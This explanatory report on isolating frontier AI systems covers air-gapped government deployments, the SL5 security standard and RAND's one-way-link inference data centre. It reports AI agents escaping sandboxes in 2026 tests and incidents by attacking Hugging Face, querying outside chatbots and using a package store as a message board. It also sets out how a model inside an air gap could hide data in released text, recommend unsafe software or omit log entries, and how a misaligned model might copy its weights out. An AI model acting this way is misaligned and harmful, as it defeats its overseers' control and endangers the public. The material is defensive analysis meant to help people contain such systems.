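|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | An AI attacks another system from outside | Yes, because the attack went over the internet |
| Questions to a public chatbot, September | An AI contacts an AI outside its sandbox | Yes, for the same reason |
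| Message board in Artifactory, May to July | An AI contacts an AI outside its sandbox | No, because Artifactory would be inside the gap as well |
| Messages through the processor cache, in tests | Two AIs exchange data through shared hardware | No, because they would still share the processor |

An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously on X said in September that almost every post drew five to ten comments asking why the company does not simply unplug the cable. According to InfoCom, the engineer replied that training needs access to many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer considers sandboxing a tractable but not simple problem.

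Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific objection in an interview with Fortune. He argued that if a company disconnected its data centres, its research teams would practically have to move into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the extra security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

The staffing problem is most severe if the air gap surrounds a single building. A company could instead run private lines from its offices to the data centre and keep the whole network off the internet. Researchers could then stay where they are, but all their computers would be inside the air gap, and with thousands of researchers, someone would eventually connect a computer to something outside it. Adler's point about acting alone is harder to answer. A company that slows its own research gives competitors time to catch up, so the burden would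 be easier to accept if they took it on too.

The red team's results still give the critics a good argument. OpenAI kept only the few outside connections it needed, and its agents found flaws in almost all of them. It could probably remove some without moving anybody to Iowa. Metrics and logs only need to travel outwards, so a data diode could carry them, although an agent might still hide data in what it sends. Authentication could run on a server inside the barrier. The researchers' commands are harder to deal with because they have to come in from outside.

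OpenAI's 2024 essay *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called the term "airgap" underspecified. The company's main concern then was theft. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) lists protections for the weights and algorithms, such as login checks, minimal access rights and a rule that several people must approve access to sensitive resources. These measures mostly control what staff and intruders can do, whereas the agents in the 2026 breaches started inside the cluster and were trying to get out.

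The essay's criticism of the term "air gap" is fair, because two networks described as air-gapped can differ in which links their owners have decided not to count. "Offline" is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI says it will keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

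## AI models on air-gapped government networks

A finished AI model only has to answer its users, so it can work without an internet connection if they are on the same isolated network. US intelligence agencies have had a large model on such a network since 2024. Training a model offline is harder, partly because thousands of researchers keep changing the training environment from their offices.

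### From one isolated model to eight suppliers

In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The claim depends on the word "major", because hobbyists were already running smaller open-weight models on computers they could disconnect from the internet. Microsoft had worked on the system for 18 months and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa for it.

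The model was static, meaning it could read users' files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said that a model that learned from secret questions might later reveal them. Keeping the model static removes that risk, but any saved conversations still contain the secrets, so staff have to guard them like other secret files.

The agencies still had to test and accredit the system. By early 2025 the government had authorised Microsoft's OpenAI service for both Secret and Top Secret work, according to Microsoft (2025), and FedScoop reports that agencies with top-secret work could use GPT-4o. Later models arrived much faster. Microsoft released GPT-5.2 to commercial customers on 11 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (Microsoft, 2026) is dated 15 January, a gap of five weeks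 compared with more than 13 months for GPT-4.

Google sells a disconnected system, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, that customers install in their own data centres. Google's Gemini models became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced in May that the US defence department had authorised the system for Secret data. The authorisation applies to the services listed in Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, so customers have to check that the AI service they want is included. Help Net Security's *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance, local productivity and AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft also offers large models for customers' own disconnected hardware.

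In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection and Microsoft. Officials gave few details about how the military would use the models, according to *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* (Financial Express).

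Anthropic was not among the eight, although the military already used its models on classified systems. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 percent of the move to other models was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military data system from Palantir, had already switched to newer OpenAI models and xAI's Grok.

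### Two meanings of "air-gapped"

Press reports and vendors use "air-gapped" both for a site with no outside link and for a classified network that is separate from the internet but joins many sites. The US military's Secret network, SIPRNet, is an example of the second kind and connects bases around the world. Microsoft's 2024 system is another example. Chappell called it isolated, but about 10,000 people could in theory reach it over a government network.

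Google describes its air-gapped system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" from the internet and from Google's public cloud, but a customer can run it across several connected data centres. A Google white paper (2025) also shows the public cloud delivering software through a "cross-domain approach". Cross-domain equipment checks data as it passes between networks with different levels of secrecy. If a customer installs this equipment permanently, the network has an outside link, however well guarded, and a buyer should ask about it.

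The more users an air-gapped network has, the more likely it is that one of them will bring in malware. Suppose each user has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of plugging in an infected drive in any month. A sealed room with 20 users would have one such accident about every 40 years on average, while a network with 10,000 users would have one every month. An intruder who gets in at one site can try to reach the model from there. Google's white paper acknowledges this danger and recommends checking every user and device again inside the network.

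### How staff run a disconnected model

Google's documentation explains how its software reaches an air-gapped site. A hardware company first delivers the servers in ready-made racks. Someone downloads the software on a computer with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive to the site and uploads the files. Staff then verify each file with a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters them.

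Google lists two ways to calculate the checksum, SHA-256 and the older MD5. SHA-256 is the better choice because researchers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 value. A matching SHA-256 checksum shows only that staff have the file Google published, which could still contain malicious code that somebody added before publication.

Patches follow a similar path. For the smaller, portable version of the system, Google's *Update and patch device* instructs staff to download the files from a Google storage service and apply them from a laptop. The laptop and the drives therefore need as much protection as the servers.

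New model weights can also come in on a drive, since one large portable drive can hold more than the GPU memory of a DGX B300 server. The same drive could carry the weights out in minutes or hours, while the covert channel between GPU partitions would need decades. Searching people and controlling drives at the door therefore protects the weights more than closing slow channels does.

Google's white paper divides the staff into three roles:

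- The infrastructure operator runs the system from day to day and has the highest administrative rights. Google, another company or the customer can take this role.
- The platform administrator works for the customer and is the only administrator who can grant access to the customer's data.
- Application operators, also on the customer's side, build and run programs within the platform administrator's rules.

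A government that lets Google act as infrastructure operator trusts Google's employees as well as its software. Google requires these employees, who have privileged access, to log in with both a password and a hardware token.

The system records what people and programs do. Google lists the operations that the system logs, including those of Vertex AI, its platform for running models. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a gateway that logs every request to a model. The air gap keeps these logs from outside security teams, so somebody inside has to read them. Where Google operates the system, its staff monitor it continuously. Otherwise, the partner or the customer has to find people with the skills and the clearance to do so.

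An air gap also keeps the model's developer from watching for misuse, so the customer's log reviewers may be the only people who would notice the model misbehaving.

Most answers stay on the network where users read them. Before one can leave, someone with the right authority has to decide that the recipient is allowed to see everything in it. Staff then carry it out on a drive or pass it through cross-domain equipment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants AI to help manage classification, because its old procedures cause "dysfunction". The pilot could speed up releases considerably, but it could also let an AI influence which documents leave the network.

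### What users give up

A model on a disconnected network cannot search the web or call an outside service. It can draw only on its training data and what staff have imported since, so it can answer an analyst's question about this morning's news only if somebody has brought that news in. Users also wait longer for new models and patches, although the five weeks for GPT-5.2 suggest that the wait for a new model can now be short.

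Developers have to bring every software library and manual into the network with them. Google offers an emulator of its air-gapped system so they can test programs outside the network first. Customers can still run agents for coding and data analysis if the agents' tools are also inside the network.

Some of the restrictions that users complain about are not caused by an air gap. One official complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The rules that a cautious organisation adds to a network may limit users more than disconnecting it does.

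### Breaches at air-gapped sites

The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant without anyone steering it from outside, because its developers had built the instructions into it. Google cites Stuxnet as an example of attackers using suppliers and deceiving people to get past an air gap.

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A framework here is a set of malicious programs that passes data between an isolated computer and the attacker. All 17 were designed for spying and used USB drives to cross the gap. In most cases, staff unknowingly carried the malware between a connected computer and an isolated one. In rarer cases, the attackers seem to have had someone on site.

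More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives. Over the previous decade, Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts, but an isolated computer stays vulnerable until somebody brings the patch in, often on another drive. In its announcement of the study, ESET warned that an air gap does not protect "outdated systems or poor employee habits".

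About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what the malware should steal. Most of the others accepted only a few commands. The attackers got past the air gap, but it prevented the continuous remote control that intruders have on ordinary networks.

Cutting off outside orders may be less effective when the attacker is an AI, because a capable agent can decide for itself what to do next and would need few of them. Large models are much harder to smuggle in than ordinary malware, but an attacker would not need to smuggle one into a site that already runs one.

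ESET could count only attacks that somebody had found. Security companies usually discover malware from reports their products send over the internet, and products on isolated computers don't send any. SecurityWeek notes that one of the frameworks, USBStealer, dates to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, while Google's air-gapped servers run Linux. This is only mildly reassuring, because the staff who use the servers may well have Windows computers.

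USB drives remained a problem after 2021. ESET later found that the group GoldenJackal had stolen data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Google also mentions an attack on air-gapped industrial control systems in eastern Europe.

### Signals through sound, light and radio

Researchers have sent data out of air-gapped computers by sound, light, heat or radio, mostly over a few metres and at rates between a few bits and a few thousand bits a second. At a thousand bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second and a page of text less than half a minute, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years. Such signals are therefore a much greater threat to passwords, keys and short messages than to a large model's weights.

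Operators have three main defences. They can shield the equipment with a metal enclosure or a metal-lined room and filter the power lines. They can keep phones and other possible receivers out of the room and place the computers away from outside walls. They can also remove unneeded parts, such as speakers, microphones, cameras and wireless cards. The US government's standards for limiting these emissions are called TEMPEST.

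ESET found no confirmed attack that used such signals and advises operators to deal with USB drives first. This is sensible for most sites, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a radio attack might leave fewer traces than an infected drive.

### What an AI inside could do through the staff

People, drives and suppliers remain as ways across an air gap. Human attackers were behind all the breaches above, so they give no direct evidence of what an AI inside would do. But staff read the AI's answers and act on them, and it could influence several of their decisions:

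| Decision | Who makes it | How an AI inside could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Which results may leave | Reviewer | By hiding data in a harmless-looking text, or by labelling a document as safe to release |
| Which software and files to bring in | Administrator | By recommending a package that is unsafe |
| Which settings and access rights to change | Administrator | By writing a script that someone runs without reading it closely |
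| Which log entries to investigate | Security staff | By leaving something out of a summary |

The hidden data in the first row would travel through one of Lampson's legitimate channels, and the leak could become large if an AI handles nearly everything that leaves the network. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official was talking about getting staff used to the technology, and the AI was on an unclassified platform. But the same rule on a secret network would give a model a chance to hide data in every document.

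The case in the second row resembles one from AISI's July tests, in which an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project. The project's maintainer was dealing with strangers and rejected the code, but an administrator who has had months of good advice from a model may check its next recommendation less carefully.

An operator can reduce these risks while still using the model. Reviewers can release short plain-text answers instead of whole files, because short text can hide less data. Administrators can limit installations to software that someone chose without the model's help. Security staff can read a sample of the original logs, including entries the model left out of its summary.

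## The SL5 standard: an air-gapped network with limits on outgoing data

The government networks above run models that somebody else trained. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues drafted rules for a company that wants to train and develop its models behind an air gap, not just run them there. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Their most unusual rule limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model weights.

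### RAND's five security levels

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined each level by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
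| SL4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same states, when the system is a top priority |

RAND (2024) lists 38 kinds of attack, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimates how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed. For example, it estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance.

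These estimates predate AI models that can take over a simulated company network. An amateur with such a model may be as dangerous as a professional was in 2024, so a company may need better defences to stay at the same security level.

Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the Task Force, guessed in her talk *Security* that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. If both accounts are right, the companies made little progress on this scale in a year and a half.

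### What an overlay is

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. Many of these controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use, but leaves the original controls in force.

For example, one control requires an organisation to use a diverse set of technologies for certain parts of its system, with a blank for listing those parts. The SL5 overlay fills the blank with the encryption devices between sites and requires at least two from different suppliers. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what it would have to change.

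The SL5 Task Force updated the standard in June 2026 and counts 43 controls in 10 families. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262 controls for a level two steps lower, which RAND designed for companies to introduce within six to 12 months. The SL5 standard is shorter because it covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Ten of its 43 controls mostly refer the reader to NIST's guide on supply chains. A company could follow all 43 and still be far from SL5, because it would also need most of the controls from existing high-security standards.

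Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation, with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They also assume a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it, so the network has no public services.

### A network with enclaves inside it

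The outer barrier surrounds what Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network. It has no connection to any outside network, but it can join several data centres and offices, including one in a city such as San Francisco. It is therefore air-gapped in the same sense as the military's Secret network. Researchers would not have to move to the data centre, although Adler feared they would.

Every computer on the network has to be in a "Red Zone", a room built to US intelligence rules for handling secrets. The room has continuous walls and shielding against radio signals, and it normally has no windows. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

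Only staff who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues reserve that level for custodians of the weights, but any researcher who wants to use the network has to enter a Red Zone. A company with thousands of researchers would find this rule very hard to follow, because it would have to vet nearly all of them as custodians or find escorts for the rest.

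The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the models that need the most protection and the machines that work directly with their weights. Training, answering prompts and studying a model's internal workings all happen there. The enclaves run only the software they need, and staff must test and cryptographically sign each program before it goes in. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

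Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants the company's best model to design and run an experiment:

1. Her request travels over an encrypted line to the data centre and enters the enclave.
2. The model writes the code for the experiment, and the code leaves the enclave through the bandwidth limit.
3. The code runs on a confined physical or virtual machine in the wider SL5 Network, where it has few privileges and no direct access to the weights.
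4. The results go back to the researcher or the model.

If she wants to use the new code to train the model, it has to pass testing and be signed before it enters the enclave. This division seems sensible, because research needs a place to try out unreviewed code, and the safest place is away from the weights. As a result, though, the wider network will contain a lot of AI-written code that no human has fully reviewed.

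### Links between sites

Data that travels between sites passes through two encryption devices in series. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's device still has to defeat the other. If each device had an independent 1 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that both did would be one in 10,000.

The flaws may not be independent, though. If two suppliers use the same encryption method, a weakness in it could affect both devices. Daily Sabah reports that the NSA warned in December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread.

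Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly. To move more data than the bandwidth limit allows, such as a copy of the weights, staff must carry it on an encrypted drive.

The drives provide a way around the cable's bandwidth limit, so Thiergart and colleagues want two people, at least one of them a custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights.

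### How the bandwidth limit protects the weights

Lampson suggested in 1973 that a customer who cannot close a leak can limit its rate. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to all data leaving an enclave, which slows a theft even if nobody notices it. The limit has to be in hardware so that an intruder who takes over the software still cannot send data faster.

The method depends on a difference in size. Model weights are enormous, while the answers that researchers need are mostly short. Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. A byte has eight bits, so the weights amount to 8 trillion bits. The time to copy them is the number of bits divided by the speed:

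| Speed limit | Time to copy the weights | Time to send 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 0.08 seconds |

A thief could copy the model overnight at 1 gigabit a second, but at 10 kilobits a second the model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. The attacker in the standard has years to work, so the middle speed is safe only if somebody notices the theft within three months.

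Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose a speed based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and they list the right threshold as an open question.

Choosing a limit is difficult because legitimate work uses the same channel that a thief would. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four characters each, would need 1,600 bits a second, so a limit of 10 kilobits a second would support only six agents. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident would have needed about 1.9 megabits a second. At that speed, a thief with the whole channel could copy the weights in 48 days.

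The company can reduce legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's private reasoning from its answers before they leave, or summarising results inside the enclave. Another of their suggestions is to send out only a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside write the code. If nine-tenths of the agents' tokens were private reasoning, the limit could be about ten times lower with that reasoning removed, and the theft would take more than a year.

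Three things could make a theft faster than the table shows. A thief could compress the weights, for example by storing each in half a byte, which would halve the time but somewhat reduce the model's quality. If several enclaves held the same model, the thief could copy a different part from each. Ten enclaves with a limit of 10 kilobits each would then leak the model in two and a half years instead of 25. Models may also become smaller for the same ability. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only while the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and that a company would need other controls if they were not.

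A thief who used the channel's full capacity would block everyone else's work, and somebody would probably notice. If he used only a tenth of it to stay hidden, the theft would take ten times as long. The standard also includes monitoring how much data leaves and checking for hidden messages. But the main advantage of the limit is that, without relying on this monitoring, the company can calculate in advance the minimum time a theft over the cable would take, which few other security measures allow.

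### What the limit lets through

A 100-character message is long enough to give another agent an instruction or the location of a shared file, and it crosses the slowest channel in the table in less than a tenth of a second. In the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each had been 100 characters of text, all of them could have crossed a 10-kilobit-per-second channel in about an hour and a half. Lowering the limit would not prevent this, because a channel too slow for such messages would also be too slow for any useful answer.

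An encryption key is also short enough to get past the limits on outgoing data, and a thief who had already stolen an encrypted drive could use the key to read it.

The limit also does little to protect a company's research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can reveal some of these in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. Thiergart considers such secrets harder to protect than weights because one may be only a few lines of code. Most research happens on the wider SL5 Network, so only the air gap and the staff keep these secrets from getting out.

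A message that leaves an enclave is still inside the air-gapped network, so a model could not use the channel alone to reach the internet. By design, it could reach the AI-written experiments in the wider network, because it is supposed to send code and plans there. But it is hard to tell a useful plan from an instruction that the model's owner would not approve.

### The model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. Like a disloyal employee, the model already has legitimate work to do inside the barrier. It might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. They expect defences against states to protect against much of this danger, and they leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

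Some of the standard's defenses against spies also work against a model that tries to copy itself. The bandwidth limit slows the model as much as it would a spy, and the rule on signed software should stop the model from running its own programs next to the weights. The enclaves' computer racks need shielding that reduces radio signals to a ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues cite foreign eavesdroppers as one reason for the shielding, and add that an advanced model might communicate by varying its hardware's emissions.

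The overlap is much smaller for sabotage. The standard's defences against insiders include interviews with people who know the employee, reports of foreign contacts, and restrictions after the employee leaves the job. A company cannot do any of this with a model. It also could not get two independent approvals from two copies of the same model, since both would probably share the same faults.

Three US agencies issued guidance in October 2026 that suggests what a later version of the SL5 standard might add. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling significant actions that an agent takes without instruction. They include using each sandbox only once where possible, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, having people and AI systems attack the monitors, and deciding in advance when to shut an agent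 down. A company with an SL5 network would need similar rules for the machines that run AI-written experiments. Otherwise a shared service on that network could become a message board, as OpenAI's package store did, without a breach of the air gap.

Postponing these measures also complicates construction. Thiergart and colleagues write that the construction rules a company needs depend on whether it wants to prevent only theft or also sabotage and "autonomy threats". They also insist that companies start building soon, so a company may have to choose a building design before it knows what protections against its own models the standard will require. Building for the stricter case would be safer.

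Thiergart said in her talk that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find something better.

### The open questions

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. It can ask employees to complete a form modelled on the US security clearance form and repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months, but it can check the answers only against lawful private sources. Government clearances would give it better information, but Thiergart considers them too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees.

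Someone may have planted text or code in the outside data a model learns from to change the model's behaviour. The standard requires a company to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing doubtful cases. The standard acknowledges that even the best detectors fail against skilled attackers. The air gap does not keep hostile content out, because staff have to carry the data across it. Screening may be the weakest part of the design, because it relies on a research breakthrough that may never come.

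The authors are also unsure whether any long-distance line can be safe from a state, even with two encryption devices. If none can, staff would have to move large amounts of data between sites by carrying it on drives.

Training one model in several enclaves would be difficult in any case, because the computers have to exchange updates, and a full set can be as large as the model. For the model in the table, one exchange would take 93 days at 1 megabit a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning could work with one exchange a day on drives, but they call this speculative. A company that cannot make that work would have to fit its largest training runs into one facility.

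The SL5 standard also leaves open whether a company gives any meaningful assurance by approving its own Red Zones. A government agency normally approves rooms that hold state secrets, but the standard lets the company's security chief or site manager approve these zones. A customer or regulator would have good reason to want an outside inspection.

### Whether companies will pay for it

One objection to the standard is that AI companies will not pay for it. AI Lab Watch, which follows the companies' safety commitments, argues that strong security is expensive and that they are likely to abandon their current plans for it. Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company might do so because it suffers only part of the harm if somebody steals or corrupts its model, and because it falls behind its competitors if it alone invests heavily in security. He estimates that full-scale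 SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them.

The Task Force replies that it is asking companies to prepare for SL5 now, not to operate under it. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They cannot do that without the right buildings and chips. Chip companies have to include security features before they finalise a design, and current AI chips lack some that the standard requires. A company that waits until it needs SL5 will therefore be years too late, however much it spends.

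A lab could make some preparations for an air gap without slowing its researchers down much. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* gives the examples of laying extra network cables without using them yet, and of recording, with employees' consent, which websites they need for their work. These records would show in advance what an air gap would disrupt.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Preparation makes it possible to switch to SL5, but the company would still have to accept slower research when it switches, probably when competition is fiercest. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and paid for compulsory monitoring, which suggests that companies will accept some delay and expense after a serious incident. But the best argument for the Task Force's approach is that OpenAI made those changes within months and could not have built a shielded data centre in that time.

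### Adoption so far

The latest version of the SL5 standard appears to be 0.1, with the changes from June 2026. No AI company is publicly known to have adopted it. The standard names OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief in its acknowledgements, but notes that this does not mean the two endorse all of it.

In July 2026, Thiergart presented the SL5 standard alongside RAND's SL3 standard at a NIST workshop on data-centre security. Luis Cosio, another SL5 author, presented "AI705", which adapts the building rules for US intelligence facilities to AI data centres. The workshop brought the SL5 standard to the attention of the people who maintain the catalogue it builds on, though an invitation to speak is not an endorsement.

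A November 2026 copy of *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a MATS page for applicants to a research training programme, mentions work on the next version of the standard. It also describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies and to measure how an air gap affects researchers' productivity. Those measurements would be especially useful because both sides of the argument about that effect have so far had to guess.

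## RAND's design for an inference data centre with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a data centre that does only inference, which means running a model that has finished training. It excludes research, which Thiergart and colleagues had to allow in their standard, where code and plans therefore keep leaving the machines that hold the weights. RAND designed the data centre for Security Level 5 and intends it to protect the weights, the algorithms, and the data that goes in and out when people use the model.

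RAND proposes dividing the system into strictly separated partitions, using data diodes to make links one-way, and letting data cross between partitions only under formally verified protocols. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two computers may exchange.

### A data centre that does one job

In March 2026, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented a plan for protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made five choices that closely resemble the limits in RAND's later proposal. They gave few reasons for each, but the likely gains and costs are fairly easy to work out:

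| Choice | What an attacker loses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-tolerant, intermittent service | A target that is always switched on | Instant answers |
| Fixed software and no networking | Updates to tamper with and network services to break into | New features, web searches and quick patches |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Unneeded functions that may contain flaws | The lower price of standard equipment |
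| Restricted physical inputs | Drives and spare parts that could carry malicious code | Easy deliveries |
| Few people on site | Staff to bribe or deceive | Quick repairs |

"No networking" is stricter than the "limited connectivity" in RAND's proposal, which has to accept questions somehow.

Comer and Young think of the data centre as a factory. A factory takes in a few known materials and turns out a known product, so its designers can leave out everything the process does not need. They argue that the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

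Most official work aims to secure general-purpose data centres. RAND's SL3 standard uses controls from NIST's catalogue to counter 31 kinds of attack. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, covers data centres that train models, run them and host applications. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft divides responsibility for security among the operator, the customers and the owners of the models. A centre that serves one organisation avoids much of this, because it has no other customers who might spy on it through shared GPUs. A good argument for the general approach is that nearly all models run in general-purpose data centres, so a modest improvement there protects far more of them.

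### How a data diode works

The simplest data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The light source sends data as flashes, which the sensor turns back into data. An ordinary link also carries light the other way, but a diode has no return path. An intruder who controlled the computers at both ends still could not send data backwards through the fibre, because there is no light source at the receiving end and no sensor at the sending end.

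A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it relies on software rules, and a flaw or a wrong setting can let that traffic through. In 2013 France's cybersecurity agency forbade the use of firewalls to connect the most critical industrial networks, such as railway switching, to less critical ones. It permitted only one-way equipment. Some products sold as data diodes enforce the direction in software. They may work well, but the buyer has to trust that software, whereas a true diode doesn't require that trust.

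A typical internet connection can't open through a diode because no reply can come back. The computer opening the connection sends a request and waits for a reply before it sends any data. It also uses acknowledgements from the receiver to detect missing data and resend it.

Engineers solve this by putting a proxy, a go-between computer, on each side of the diode. The first proxy answers the sender as if it were the destination and collects the data. It then sends the data through the diode without waiting for a response. The second proxy opens a new connection to the real destination and delivers what arrived. The sender still gets an acknowledgement, but this confirms only that the first proxy has the data.

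Losses in between are hard to repair because the receiver cannot ask for another copy. Suppose a file travels as 10,000 packets and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting lost. The chance that all of them arrive is 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000. Engineers have two main remedies:

- The first proxy can send every packet three times. If losses are independent, a packet disappears only when all three copies do, which happens once in a billion times, and the whole file fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The price is three times the traffic.
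- It can add an error-correcting code. A simple one adds an eleventh packet to every ten, calculated so that the receiver can rebuild any one that is missing. This costs only 10 percent more traffic, and the file arrives complete about 95 percent of the time. Stronger codes do better.

In practice, data is often lost in bursts, for instance when the receiving computer is briefly too busy, so it helps to spread the copies out in time.

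The US Naval Research Laboratory tried a compromise with its Network Pump, which carries data one way but lets acknowledgements return. This makes ordinary protocols much easier to use. But if intruders control both sides, the receiver can signal to the sender by delaying the acknowledgements, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. To guarantee that information flows only one way, a designer has to give up the acknowledgements as well.

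### Why questions and answers need two paths

An inference data centre needs two one-way paths, one to receive questions and one to send answers. With only an inward-pointing diode, it could not send answers, although nobody could steal the weights through that diode. It could send answers through an outward-pointing diode, but would then need another path to receive questions.

Two diodes pointing in opposite directions can easily undo each other's protection. If they join the same two computers, an intruder can send a command through one, read the result from the other and then send the next command, much as over an ordinary cable. The Singaporean company ST Engineering, for example, sells a gateway that uses several diodes and additional software to carry live web transactions in both directions.

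The diodes are still useful in such a system because they force all incoming data through one point and all outgoing data through another, and designers can put a suitable check at each. Military networks have used checking devices called guards since the late 1970s. A guard reads each message and passes only what fits its rules, for example on sender, format or length.

Researchers have also built tools that turn a grammar, an exact description of valid messages, into a circuit that rejects any message that doesn't match. An intruder can't alter a fixed circuit remotely, as they might a program. But some of these circuits run on reprogrammable chips, so the operator also has to control who can reprogram them.

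A check on a link helps only if nearly all communication uses that link. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* states this condition for a different scheme, in which inspectors tap a data centre's traffic to verify which models it runs. The condition also applies to RAND's diodes, which cannot stop a signal that leaves through the power supply or a drive carried in somebody's pocket. The barrier therefore depends as much on the limits on staff and deliveries as on the fibre.

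### One question's path through the partitions

RAND recommends emergency response as one of the uses. Suppose a river is rising and a county official wants to know which of three hospitals to evacuate first. The steps below illustrate how partitions, diodes and verified protocols could handle her question, but the layout is not RAND's own plan.

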